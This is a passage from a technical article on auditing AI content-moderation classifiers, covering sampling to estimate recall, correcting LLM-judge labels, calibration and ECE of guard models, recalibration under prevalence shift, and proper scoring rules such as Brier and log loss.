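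For any large clean sample, this bound is close to $3/n$, which statisticians call the rule of three. Here it allows up to 97 misses among the 97,120 unflagged requests. If the count of 900 correct flags is exact, recall is at least 900/997, or about 90%. If the deployer has only estimated that count from 500 labels, the low end of the estimate is 783, and the lower bound on recall drops to about 89%.

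The example has 100 misses, slightly above the bound, so a clean sample would be one of the draws for which a 95% bound fails. The chance of a clean sample is 4.5%.

When prevalence is lower, a sample of the same size with no misses supports a much weaker claim about recall. At 0.1% prevalence there are only 90 correct flags, but the sample is still consistent with up to about 98 misses overall, so the deployer can claim only that recall is at least 48%. Claiming at least 90% would take about 29,000 labels with no misses. The bound also assumes that labellers make no mistakes. If they overlook one harmful request in five, the earlier limit of 97 misses rises to 121.

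### Sampling where misses are likely

Scores help the deployer look in the right places. Say the threshold is 0.5, and 7,120 unflagged requests score between 0.1 and 0.5 and contain 90 of the misses. The other 90,000 score below 0.1 and contain 10. In stratified sampling, the deployer draws a separate random sample from each of these groups, or strata, and adds up the results:

$$\hat M = \sum_h N_h\,\frac{k_h}{n_h}$$

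People label $n_h$ of the $N_h$ requests in stratum $h$ and find $k_h$ misses. With 1,500 labels in each stratum, the deployer can expect to find about 19 misses instead of three. The standard error (the typical distance between an estimate and the truth) falls from about 57 misses to 32. Simple random sampling would need about 9,500 labels to reach the same standard error.

Stratified sampling is a special case of inverse-probability weighting, which works whenever the deployer knows the probability $\pi_i$ with which it selected each item $i$. The estimate of recall is

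$$\hat r = \frac{\sum_{i} y_i c_i/\pi_i}{\sum_{i} y_i/\pi_i}$$

where the sums run over the labelled items, $y_i$ is 1 if the item is harmful, and $c_i$ is 1 if the classifier flagged it. An item that had a 1-in-60 chance of selection counts as 60 items. In the example, every request from the bottom stratum has that weight, so a single miss found there raises the estimate by 60.

People sometimes leave out large weights like this one. *Agile Modeling* (2023), a study of quickly built image classifiers, sampled images by score band and dropped the weights, partly because the lowest band's weight would have been extremely large. This produces a fairly balanced set with many hard cases, but recall on that set is not the same as recall on traffic. If the chatbot's deployer labelled 1,500 flagged requests and 1,500 from each unflagged stratum and ignored the weights, it would report a recall of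 96% instead of 90%.

Never sampling low scores is worse, because weighting can't correct for items that had no chance of being selected. Suppose users adopt a code the classifier doesn't recognise, and 500 more harmful requests arrive with scores near zero. A deployer that labels only requests scoring at least 0.1 would still estimate 90 misses and a recall of 91%, while the true recall is 60%. With 1,500 labels in the bottom stratum, it would probably have found about eight of the misses there.

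If the deployer labels 1,500 requests from the lowest-scoring stratum and finds no misses, the rule of three still gives an upper bound of 180 misses among the stratum's 90,000 requests. Stratifying improves the estimate of recall, but a firm lower bound still requires labeling many requests that look harmless.

The savings from stratified sampling vary. Wei and colleagues used a separate small classifier to sort comments from a large public dataset into strata. Their best way of dividing the comments saved up to half of the labels that random sampling needs, while the worst saved none. On six Reddit forums they saved between 15% and 42%. They recommend making the strata equal in size and labeling a few comments in each before deciding how to divide the remaining labels. The ideal number of labels for a stratum is proportional to its size times the standard deviation of its labels. A bad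 sorting classifier makes the estimate noisier but can't bias it, because people supply the labels. In *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025), which uses a classifier to find paragraphs about wages, labeling 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands cut the spread of the recall estimate from 0.034 to 0.014.

Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that the image-sharing platform Pinterest has run daily for over a year. It estimates the share of views that go to content breaking a policy. The probability of selecting an item is proportional to

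$$w = C^{\nu}\,(s^{\gamma} + \epsilon)$$

where $C$ is the number of views and $s$ is a risk score from an existing safety model. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps every item's probability above zero. With $\nu$ and $\gamma$ both set to 1, samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone.

Sampling more violations can make the estimate less precise. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 1 made the confidence interval 46% narrower, which would otherwise take more than three times as many labels. Raising it to 4 made violations a fifth of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at 1 because a few low-score items with very large weights dominated each estimate. At that setting, 10,000 labels carried about as much information as 100. Making the risk scores less accurate widened the interval by up to 63% but didn't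 bias the estimate, so a deployer can keep using this method if the scores get worse. Meta also samples more heavily where it expects violations, and publishes the result as a 95% range.

Active testing, introduced in *Active Testing* (2021), uses the labels collected so far to choose the next item. The auditor rates how informative each item's label would be and picks an item with probability proportional to that rating. A plain average over these items would be biased, so *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (2025) uses a reweighted average that removes the bias. Rare harms are a difficult case for methods like these. *Low-Shot Validation* (2021) notes that existing stratified methods either start from hundreds of labels or assume a budget of thousands. According to *Semisupervised Classifier Evaluation and Recalibration* (2012), earlier sampling methods also assume a fixed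 threshold, which is a drawback for a deployer still choosing its own.

### Using a language model as a labeller

Another way to save money is to have a language model judge label each item, with the policy in its prompt. Dobi and colleagues estimate that this cuts the cost per thousand labels by about 95%. But judges make mistakes that the deployer has to correct for.

Suppose a judge has recall $a$ and false positive rate $b$, and a share $\theta$ of the items is harmful. The judge will mark a share $q = a\theta + b(1-\theta)$ as harmful. Solving for $\theta$ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists have used since 1978 to correct for imperfect medical tests:

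$$\hat\theta = \frac{q - b}{a - b}$$

The judge in *SARSteer* (2025), a study of safety in language models that accept audio, provides an example of realistic error rates. On 500 responses that people had also labelled, it marked 183 of the 186 harmful ones and 43 of the 314 harmless ones as unsafe, so $a$ is 98.4% and $b$ is 13.7%. If this judge labelled all 2,880 flagged requests in the running example, it would mark about 40.2% as harmful, well above the true precision of 31%. The correction gives (0.402 − 0.137)/(0.984 − 0.137), or 31.3%.

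The correction works only if the judge's error rates are the same on the new items. Harmless requests that one classifier has already wrongly flagged may well be harder than average to judge. If the judge wrongly marked 20% of them as harmful, it would mark 44.5% of all the flagged items as harmful, and a correction that still used the 13.7% error rate would put precision at 36%.

Prediction-powered inference avoids borrowing error rates by having people label a random sample of the same traffic. With $m$ items labelled by people and $n$ others labelled only by the judge, the estimate is

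$$\hat\theta = \bar Y_m + \lambda\,(\bar J_n - \bar J_m)$$

Here $\bar Y_m$ is the share of labeled requests that people marked harmful, and $\bar J_m$ and $\bar J_n$ are the shares that the judge marked harmful among the labeled requests and the rest. Suppose people label 300 of the flagged requests and find 33% harmful. The judge marks 42% of those 300 as harmful and 40% of the remaining 2,580. The sample therefore probably contains slightly too many harmful requests, and with $\lambda$ at 0.68 the estimate drops to 0.33 + 0.68 × (0.40 − 0.42), or 31.6%.

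The estimate is unbiased for any fixed $\lambda$, even if the judge is biased, and a good choice of $\lambda$ makes it at least as precise as an estimate from the human labels alone (*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, 2026). The best value depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the human ones. In this example, adding the judge's labels narrows the 95% interval from about ±5.2 points to ±3.4, according to the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026). Getting the same precision from human labels alone would take about 700 of them instead of 300.

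Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference has a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen in large samples, but prediction-powered inference needs fresh human labels from the traffic being measured. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) simulated a human-labelled set whose share of positive items differed from that of the test data. Of the five estimators they compared, only Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased. It suits a deployer when the prevalence of harmful content has changed but the judge's error rates have not.

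Reusing those error rates to compare two systems is risky. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found that the bias from a mismatch is proportional to $1/(a-b)$. One judge's $a-b$ was 0.38 on one model's answers to biology questions and only 0.09 on another's. When the comparison used the same error rates for both models, the corrected result ranked the less accurate model higher with high confidence. A deployer choosing between two classifiers should therefore measure the judge's errors separately on the items each one flags.

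Neither method saves many human labels when estimating recall, because so few unflagged requests are harmful. The *SARSteer* judge would mark about 13,400 of the 97,120 unflagged requests as harmful, but only about 98 of those would be real misses. An error of 0.1 percentage points in its estimated false positive rate would change the corrected count by about 115, which is more than the total number of misses. With prediction-powered inference, 3,000 human labels would give about the same precision as 3,020 labels without it.

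Lee and colleagues worked out when a corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than using the same human labels directly on the test items. By their formula, if half the items are harmful, the judge must be right about 85% of the time on both harmful and harmless items. If 1% are harmful, it must be right 99% of the time, and if 0.1% are harmful, 99.9%. Dobi and colleagues focus on their judge's false positive rate for the same reason. At a prevalence of 0.1%, a judge with 90% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate would overstate prevalence by 90%.

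The judge is too unreliable to supply the labels, but it can still help the deployer choose which requests people should label. Suppose it sorts the unflagged requests into 13,400 suspicious ones and 83,700 others, and people label about 2,270 of the first group and 730 of the second. Using only these human labels, the standard error of the estimated number of misses falls from 57 to about 28.

### When the judge and the classifier make the same mistakes

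That halving assumes the judge catches 98% of what the classifier missed. The 98% was measured on harmful items in general, and requests that got past one model may also get past another. If the judge caught only 60 of the 100 misses, the same 3,000 labels would give a standard error of about 70, which is worse than simple random sampling. The estimate would still be unbiased. A deployer that instead used the judge's own labels and corrected them using the 98% figure would estimate 55 misses instead of 100, and a recall of 94%, even if it knew the judge's false positive rate exactly.

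Recent studies suggest that language models often make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models used as judges overestimated the accuracy of weaker models because they marked wrong answers as correct when they would have made the same mistake. They overestimated accuracy most for models from their own provider.

Choosing a judge from another provider doesn't solve the problem, though. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, and a stronger correlation among the most accurate judges, including those from different providers. By the standard formula for averaging correlated measurements, ten judges with the average correlation provide about as much information as three and a half independent ones. Asking one judge several times helps even less. *When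 the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) found that repeated votes add little when errors are correlated.

A different kind of model may not make independent errors either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with cheaper, faster decision models and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Possible causes include similar training and human raters following unwritten conventions, but the paper's data can't distinguish between them. If unwritten conventions are the cause, some of the "errors" come from gaps in the instructions, and a clearer policy would remove them.

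Judges can also be less accurate on the inputs an auditor most wants to check. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared harmfulness judges with human labels on responses to adversarial prompts, which people write to get around a model's safeguards. The judges separated harmful from harmless responses poorly across different attacks, and judges validated on one model's responses did worse on another's.

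A deployer can test whether the judge shares the classifier's errors by running it on the misses that people have already found. The sample stratified by score should contain about 19 of these misses. A judge with 98% recall would probably fail to flag none or one of them, while a judge with 60% recall would fail to flag seven or eight. But nearly all 19 will have scores above 0.1, so the test provides little evidence about harmful requests that both models rate as clearly harmless. People still need to label low-scoring traffic to find those.

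## Do the scores match how often content is harmful?

Scores are calibrated if they agree with observed frequencies, so that 70% of the inputs scored 0.7 are harmful. With $S$ for the score and $Y=1$ for a harmful input, the condition is

$$P(Y=1 \mid S=s) = s \quad \text{for every } s$$

A deployer can read calibrated scores as probabilities, add up a week's scores to estimate how many requests were harmful, and set a threshold based on how bad misses are relative to false alarms. Good error rates don't guarantee calibration. If a provider squared every score and the threshold, the classifier would flag the same inputs and have the same error rates, but a score of 0.7 would become 0.49.

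### From labelled scores to a reliability diagram

An auditor checks calibration by sorting labelled inputs into bins by score and comparing each bin's average score with the share of its inputs that are harmful. The table shows this comparison for the running example of 100,000 requests, with made-up average scores.

| Score | Requests | Average score | Harmful | Share harmful | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
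| Below 0.1 | 90,000 | 0.02 | 10 | 0.0001 | 0.020 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 7,120 | 0.25 | 90 | 0.013 | 0.237 |
| 0.5 to 0.9 | 1,880 | 0.70 | 300 | 0.160 | 0.540 |
| Above 0.9 | 1,000 | 0.95 | 600 | 0.600 | 0.350 |

A reliability diagram plots one point per bin, with the average score on the horizontal axis and the share harmful on the vertical axis. The points for a calibrated classifier lie on the diagonal. All four points here lie below it, so the average score is too high in every bin. The sum of the scores gives an expected total of about 5,850 harmful requests, but the actual total is 1,000.

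The expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average gap weighted by the number of inputs in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{N}\,\bigl|\bar y_m - \bar s_m\bigr|$$

Bin $m$ holds $n_m$ of the $N$ inputs, $\bar s_m$ is their average score and $\bar y_m$ is the share that is harmful. For the table, the calculation is

$$0.0179 + 0.0169 + 0.0102 + 0.0035 = 0.0485$$

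or just under 5%. (A deployer would label a sample from each bin instead of every request, but would still weight the bins by their share of traffic.)

The flagged requests have an average score of 0.79, but only 31% of them are harmful, a gap of 47 points. The overall ECE is still only 5% because flagged requests make up less than 3% of traffic. When harm is rare, a deployer learns more from the gap among flagged requests, or among requests near its threshold, than from the overall ECE.

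### Where ECE misleads

ECE depends on how the scores are binned. Suppose 100 inputs score 0.6 and 40 of them are harmful, while another 100 score 0.8 and all of them are harmful. With a separate bin for each group, both gaps are 0.2 and the ECE is 20%. With one bin from 0.5 to 1, the average score and the share harmful are both 0.7, so the ECE is zero. An auditor can check for this by recalculating ECE with different bins. Hu's *Safety-Flag*, a July 2026 benchmark of models used for content moderation, compared ten equal-width bins with ten bins holding equal numbers of items, and the results differed by at most 0.3 points.

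Small samples push ECE up. A perfectly calibrated classifier has a true ECE of zero. But if its scores are evenly spread between 0 and 1 and grouped into ten bins, its measured ECE will be about 7% on average with 200 labels, and still about 2% with 2,000. With 200 labels, each bin holds 20 inputs, and the share that is harmful will usually miss the average score by several points through chance. ECE counts the size of each gap and ignores its direction, so the gaps can't cancel out. Hu pooled seven datasets of about 200 items each to reduce this bias. An auditor can estimate the bias by randomly relabeling each input, using its score as the probability that it is harmful, and recalculating ECE. If the measured ECE is no higher than the recalculated one, it isn't evidence of miscalibration.

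A useless classifier can also have a perfect ECE. If 1% of requests are harmful and the classifier returns 0.01 for every request, its average score matches the share that are harmful, so its ECE is zero even though it can't distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Auditors therefore need to read ECE alongside recall and the false positive rate, or replace it with a scoring rule that penalises both poor calibration and failure to separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

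Published ECE figures for guard models usually use confidence in the predicted label rather than the harm score. A request that scores 0.2 gets the label "harmless", and the classifier's confidence in that label is 0.8. The auditor bins the labels by confidence and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of labels that are correct. In the running example, labels with confidence above 0.9 have an average confidence of 98.0%, and 99.5% of them are correct. The rest have an average confidence of 74%, and 81% of them are correct. The ECE is only 2.1%, and the classifier looks underconfident, even though its harm scores are far too high.

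Both results are right. A score of 0.25 for a harmless request overstates the harm, which is the same as having too little confidence in the label "harmless". Nearly all requests are harmless, so these underconfident labels far outnumber the overconfident flags in the same bins, and the bin averages hide the overconfidence. To know what a score of 0.9 means, a deployer needs the calibration of the harm score.

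### What studies of guard models found

Liu and colleagues published the first broad study of guard models' calibration in October 2024. They ran nine open models on twelve public datasets and measured confidence in the predicted label. Most models were overconfident, with the bulk of their predictions made at 90% to 100% confidence. WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on replies, at 11.4%. Liu and colleagues regard anything above 10% as poor.

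ECE varied widely between datasets, which the averages don't show. For Meta's first Llama Guard, it was 9.0% on one set of prompts and 68.1% on another. ECE also depended on which chatbot wrote the replies being classified. On replies to adversarial prompts, Llama Guard's ECE was 10.5% when Llama 2 wrote them and 49.4% when a model called Solar did. These two figures come from small subsets of one dataset, so chance accounts for part of the difference. Still, a deployer who replaces its chatbot should expect the same guard model score to correspond to a different rate of harmful content, even if the users and the guard model stay the same.

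The most quoted result is WildGuard's. On adversarial prompts it had an F1 of 92.8%, better than any other model, and an ECE of 34.9%. If both figures come from the same items and the same threshold, most of that calibration error comes from underconfidence. An F1 of 92.8% requires at least 86.6% of the labels to be correct, and overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the share of wrong labels, which is at most 13.4%. At least 21 of the 35 points must therefore come from labels that were right more often than the model's confidence implied. This is a milder fault than being confidently wrong under attack. A deployer who sends low-confidence cases to reviewers would waste the reviewers' time on prompts that WildGuard had already labelled correctly.

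Hu tested six general-purpose language models and four guard models on the same items, half of them harmful. The general-purpose models averaged 94% confidence but only 74% accuracy. The guard models were better calibrated, with expected calibration errors (ECEs) from 7.6% to 17.8%, but two of them were trained on data that overlaps with the benchmark. Excluding the overlapping datasets, the guard models' average ECE was 13%, compared with 20.5% for the general-purpose models.

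OLMo-2-7B was the best calibrated of the five general-purpose models that Hu ranked, with an ECE of 12.7%, but it also missed 54% of the harmful items, more than any of the others. Llama-3.1-8B was the worst calibrated, with an ECE of 36.8%, because it confidently flagged 85% of the harmless items. When Hu calculated ECE separately for each class, Llama's was 3% on harmful items and 73% on harmless ones, while OLMo's was 31% on harmful items and 6% on harmless ones.

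From these figures, we can calculate ECE for traffic where only 1% of items are harmful, assuming the items in each class stay the same. The harmless items would determine almost the whole result, so Llama's ECE would rise to about 72% and OLMo's would fall to about 6%. OLMo would look well calibrated while still missing more than half of the harmful items.

Calibration can also fail when a guard model receives text in an unfamiliar format, such as when a deployer adds tools to its chatbot. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B on ordinary prompts and replies, where its ECE was between 2% and 9%. On three datasets containing records of AI agents using tools or tasks in which the input includes a custom policy, its ECE rose to between 40% and 49%. Every other open guard model they tested exceeded 30% on at least one of these three datasets.

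These studies mostly cover models whose weights anyone can download. Liu and colleagues excluded moderation APIs, and Pham and colleagues could not calculate ECE for Claude Sonnet 4.5 or GPT-5.2 because the APIs returned no log-probabilities. Hu could get log-probabilities for GPT-4.1 mini, whose ECE was 14.6%, but not for the newer GPT-5.4 mini.

When log-probabilities are unavailable, an auditor can ask the model to state its confidence. Hu had each model give a number from 1 to 10. For all six general-purpose models, these stated scores were better calibrated than confidence from log-probabilities, but worse at separating correct labels from incorrect ones. Because there are at most ten values, many inputs get the same score, and a deployer has fewer thresholds to choose from.

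### What providers say their scores mean

The documentation for commercial services describes several different quantities, all on a scale from 0 to 1. OpenAI's developer guide, *Moderation*, defines each category score as the model's confidence that the input contains that kind of content, but doesn't give the rate at which content with a particular score is actually harmful. An older version of the guide, copied in the forum post *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API*, included a warning that the scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities".

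The current guide no longer has that sentence, but its removal isn't evidence that the scores are now calibrated. *OpenAI Moderation*, a page by Mozilla.ai about its software for calling the same endpoint, describes the output as a calibrated probability for each category. OpenAI's own information sheet on the model doesn't support that claim. Its performance measure, AUPRC, depends only on how the scores rank the inputs, so it would be the same if OpenAI squared every score.

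OpenAI's API also doesn't return the threshold for each category. In *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asked the company to publish the thresholds. If OpenAI applies one fixed threshold per category, a deployer can use its own logs to narrow each threshold to the range between the highest unflagged score and the lowest flagged score in that category.

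The content filter in AWS's Bedrock service returns one of six values (0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1). AWS's *Score definitions* explicitly says that these measure severity, meaning how strongly the content matches the definition of a harm, and not the model's certainty. A mild insult could therefore get a low score even if the model were certain that it was an insult. For personal data, Bedrock returns a confidence score instead. Salesforce's *Toxicity Scoring with Models API* says only that a higher score means a reply is more likely to be toxic.

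A severity score isn't meant to be a probability, but a deployer can turn any of these scores into probabilities by labelling a sample of its own traffic and recording how often content at each score breaks its policy. For Bedrock's filter, this produces a table with six rows.

### How prevalence changes the meaning of a score

Even perfectly calibrated scores stop being calibrated when prevalence changes. Odds make the calculation easy. The odds of an event with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$, so a probability of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an input with score $s$ is harmful are

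$$\frac{P(Y=1\mid s)}{P(Y=0\mid s)} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{P(s\mid Y=1)}{P(s\mid Y=0)}$$

where $\pi$ is the prevalence. The last fraction, the likelihood ratio, is how many times as common the score is among harmful inputs as among harmless ones. Label shift leaves this ratio as it was and changes only the first factor.

Say that a provider calibrates its classifier on a dataset in which half the inputs are harmful, and 90% of the inputs that score 0.9 are harmful. The odds are 9 and the prevalence odds are 1, so the likelihood ratio is 9. On traffic with 1% prevalence, the prevalence odds are 1/99. The odds for the same score are then 9/99, or 1/11, which is a probability of 1/12, or about 8%. For any score calibrated at prevalence $\pi_0$ and applied at prevalence $\pi_1$, the corrected probability $p$ satisfies

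$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{\pi_1/(1-\pi_1)}{\pi_0/(1-\pi_0)}$$

The table gives the results for scores calibrated at 50% prevalence.

| Score | 10% prevalence | 1% prevalence | 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 21% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 50% | 8.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 50% | 9% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 91% | 50% |

The best threshold therefore depends on prevalence too. If a deployer considers a miss 20 times as bad as a false alarm, it should flag any input whose odds of being harmful exceed 1 to 20. This means flagging scores above 0.83 at 1% prevalence and above 0.98 at 0.1%. If prevalence fell from 1% to 0.1% and the deployer left the threshold at 0.83, it would flag some inputs with only about a 1-in-200 chance of being harmful.

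*Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reviews 241 papers that use or study Google's Perspective API, which closes at the end of 2026. It reports that the API's developer, Jigsaw, normalised the scores against a dataset with equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments. Ordinary comment sections don't have that mix, yet researchers kept applying thresholds to the scores, often without reporting which ones.

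Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, measured how far Perspective's scores were from the actual frequency of toxic tweets. They collected 8.93 million tweets that mentioned or replied to candidates in the UK's 2017 general election and had people label 1,000 of them. A tweet that scored about 0.7 had about a 0.2 probability of being toxic.

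The balanced dataset explains the direction of this error, but probably not its size. By the formula above, a score of 0.7 corresponds to a 20% chance of toxicity when just under 10% of tweets are toxic. Toxic tweets were probably rarer than that, because the five annotators each labelled only 12 to 103 of the 1,000 tweets as toxic, even though Vidgen and colleagues had deliberately included many high-scoring ones. At a prevalence of 2%, the formula would give 4.5%. If so, either election tweets differ from Jigsaw's dataset in more than prevalence, or the annotators applied a different standard. The formula gives a good first guess when a deployer has no labels, but fitting the scores to actual labels is better.

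### Recalibrating from outside

To recalibrate a classifier, a deployer fits a function that converts each returned score into a probability. It needs pairs of scores and correct labels, but not the model's weights. The standard methods first convert the score into log-odds, $z = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, and then convert an adjusted value back:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(az+b)}}$$

Platt scaling fits both $a$ and $b$ to the labels. Temperature scaling fixes $b$ at zero and fits only the temperature, $T = 1/a$. A temperature above 1 moves every score toward 0.5. Hu's best temperatures for the general-purpose models ranged from 2.7 to 9.0, and at 9.0 a score of 0.99 becomes 0.62. Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases as the score rises. It can follow any rising curve, but needs more labels to do so reliably.

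If the score an API returns is the probability the model assigned to "harmful", an auditor can calculate $z$ from it and apply temperature scaling to a two-way label without the logits, the raw numbers from which a model calculates its probabilities. Liu and colleagues write that their methods don't work for closed models that withhold logits, which is too pessimistic in this case. The conversion fails when the API rounds scores to exactly 0 or 1, because the log-odds are then infinite.

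Temperature scaling can't correct for prevalence. It leaves a score of 0.5 at 0.5 and never moves another score across that point, so no temperature can turn 0.9 into 8%, the probability it corresponds to at 1% prevalence. Platt scaling can make this correction because it can add a constant to the log-odds, which is all the correction requires. Going from 50% prevalence to 1% means setting $a$ to 1 and $b$ to $-\ln 99$, or about −4.6. Temperature scaling looks so effective in studies partly because their test items are often balanced.

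To recalibrate the scores, Vidgen and colleagues drew 50 tweets from each score band of width 0.05, so that high scores were as well represented as low ones. Five trained annotators labelled each tweet without seeing its score, and the majority vote set the label. Vidgen and colleagues then fitted a smooth curve with a margin of uncertainty, and isotonic regression gave a similar result. To test the curve, they refitted it on 80% of the tweets and applied it to the remaining 20%. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, fell from 0.25 to 0.06.

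Sampling evenly across scores doesn't bias a flexible calibration curve, even without weights. Within a narrow band of scores, each tweet is equally likely to be sampled, so the toxic share of the sample is an unbiased estimate of the toxic share of that band. Recalibration therefore takes less work than estimating recall, which depends on how many inputs lie in each band. A deployer that has drawn a sample stratified by score can reuse those labels. Vidgen and colleagues found that the curve became more precise with each additional label, but the gains were slowing by 1,000 labels. The curve was least certain between about 0.5 and 0.8, where annotators disagreed most, and they suggest concentrating further labels there.

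The resulting probability reflects the annotators' standard of harm. The annotator who found 12 toxic tweets and the one who found 103 would have produced very different curves from the same scores. With a majority vote, "20% likely to be toxic" means a 20% chance that most of the five annotators would call the tweet toxic. A deployer should use annotators who apply its own policy.

Recalibration also can't make a classifier better at separating harmful inputs from harmless ones. The fitted function never reverses the order of two scores, so any threshold on the new scale flags the same inputs as some threshold on the old one. Vidgen and colleagues also recalibrated an academic hate speech classifier, and the resulting probabilities never went above 0.4, so no tweet could score high enough for a deployer to be confident that it was hateful.

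An external auditor can recalibrate scores on a test set, but the resulting probabilities apply at the test set's prevalence. Since the auditor doesn't know the prevalence on a given platform, the most useful thing to publish is the likelihood ratio for each band of scores. A platform can multiply that ratio by its own prevalence odds to get the odds that an input in that band is harmful, provided that its harmful and harmless inputs resemble those in the test set.

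### Why a fit expires

Recalibration works well when the new inputs come from the same source as the labels. Hu fitted a temperature on half of the pooled items and tested it on the other half, and ECE fell by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Liu and colleagues instead fitted theirs on one small dataset, XSTest, and applied it to all the others. WildGuard's average ECE on prompts barely changed, from 14.4% to 14.0%, and MD-Judge's on replies worsened from 11.4% to 14.5%. On the new formats, temperature scaling lowered the ECE of Pham and colleagues' own guard model from between 25% and 38% to between 12% and 22%. They got it below 10% only by changing how they trained the model, which a customer of an API can't do.

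Methods that use no labels can fail badly. In contextual calibration, the auditor sends an empty input, such as a single space, and treats the model's answer as its built-in bias. WildGuard gives a space a 99.5% probability of being safe. The correction divides the model's probabilities by this bias, which multiplies the odds of "unsafe" by 199 for every input. Liu and colleagues found that WildGuard's ECE then fell almost to zero on two datasets that contain only harmful prompts, where calling everything unsafe is always right, but rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on a dataset with many harmless prompts. The model was probably right to consider a space safe, so there was little bias to correct.

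How much a deployer has to redo depends on what changed. If only prevalence has changed, the deployer can keep the shape of the fitted curve and correct the odds. In the running example, 60% of the requests that score above 0.9 are harmful at 1% prevalence. When prevalence falls to 0.1%, the correction gives 13%, and the only new labels needed are those for estimating prevalence. If half the requests are now in Portuguese, the relationship between score and harm may be different in that language, so the deployer needs labeled Portuguese requests and possibly a separate curve. After a model change, the scores may be on a different scale, so the deployer has to fit a new curve.

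Concept shift is harder to notice because ECE can fall while the classifier gets worse. Suppose the 490 misses added by the earlier policy change on betting tips all score below 0.1. The raw scores had been overstating harm, so the additional harmful requests bring the harmful share closer to the average score, and ECE falls from 4.8% to 4.3%. If a deployer had recalibrated before the policy change, its probabilities would still add up to 1,000 harmful requests when there are now 1,500. It would find the other 500 only by relabelling low-scoring requests under the new policy.

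## How do scoring rules show whether the scores have become worse?

An auditor comparing two dates needs a measure that gets worse both when the scores drift from the true frequencies and when the classifier becomes less able to separate harmful inputs from harmless ones. ECE measures only the first problem. A scoring rule assigns a loss to each score once the correct label is known, and the auditor averages the losses. The rule is proper if forecasters minimize their expected loss by reporting the probability they believe.

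Most of this section uses the same small example. In spring, a deployer labels 1,000 posts. The API scored 800 of them 0.1, and 40 of those (5%) are harmful. It scored the other 200 posts 0.9, and 120 of those (60%) are harmful.

### Why the Brier score rewards the true probability

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a way to grade rain forecasts that forecasters couldn't beat by reporting something other than what they believed. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed the average squared error. With $y=1$ for a harmful input and $y=0$ for a harmless one, the Brier score of $N$ inputs is

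$$B = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(s_i-y_i)^2$$

(Brier added up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so his version is twice as large.) Lower is better. If a share $p$ of some group of inputs is harmful and the classifier gives them all the score $s$, the expected loss is

$$p(1-s)^2+(1-p)s^2=(s-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the score, and the squared term is zero only when $s=p$. So the true probability is the unique best answer.

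If $p$ is the probability that an input is harmful and $s$ is the classifier's score, the expected absolute error is $p(1-s)+(1-p)s$, or $p+s(1-2p)$. For any $p$ below 0.5, this is lowest when the score is 0, even if 30% of the inputs are harmful. Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 doesn't distinguish a score of 0.3 from a score of 0.01, because both produce the same label. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a rule like accuracy proper but not strictly proper, because no score does better in expectation than the true probability, but others can do equally well.

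A provider could exploit this by turning every 0.1 in the example into 0 and every 0.9 into 1. The absolute error would improve from 0.196 to 0.120 and accuracy would stay at 88%, even though every score would now indicate certainty and 120 of them would be wrong. The Brier score would get worse, rising from 0.106 to 0.120.

### The logarithmic score, and what happens at zero

The logarithmic score, also called log loss, assigns a loss of $-\ln s$ to a harmful input and $-\ln(1-s)$ to a harmless one. It is also strictly proper, but it penalizes confident mistakes much more than the Brier score does. If the classifier gives a harmful post a score of 0.1, the log loss is 2.3. At 0.01 it is 4.6, and at 0.001 it is 6.9. The corresponding Brier losses are 0.81, 0.98 and 0.998, so the Brier score hardly distinguishes the last two.

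If an API returns exactly 0 for a harmful post, the loss is infinite, and so is the average for the whole test set. This can happen through rounding alone, since 0.004 becomes 0.00 at two decimals. Auditors usually replace 0 and 1 with values slightly inside the range, and the choice matters. If ten harmful posts in 1,000 come back as 0, replacing the zeros with 0.005 adds 0.053 to the average, while replacing them with one in a million adds 0.138. An auditor should fix the replacement value in advance and use it on both dates. If the provider starts returning more decimals between audits, the auditor should round the new scores to the old precision, or the log score may change when the model hasn't. (Zeros that mean "not checked", like those OpenAI returns for images in text-only categories, should be left out altogether.)

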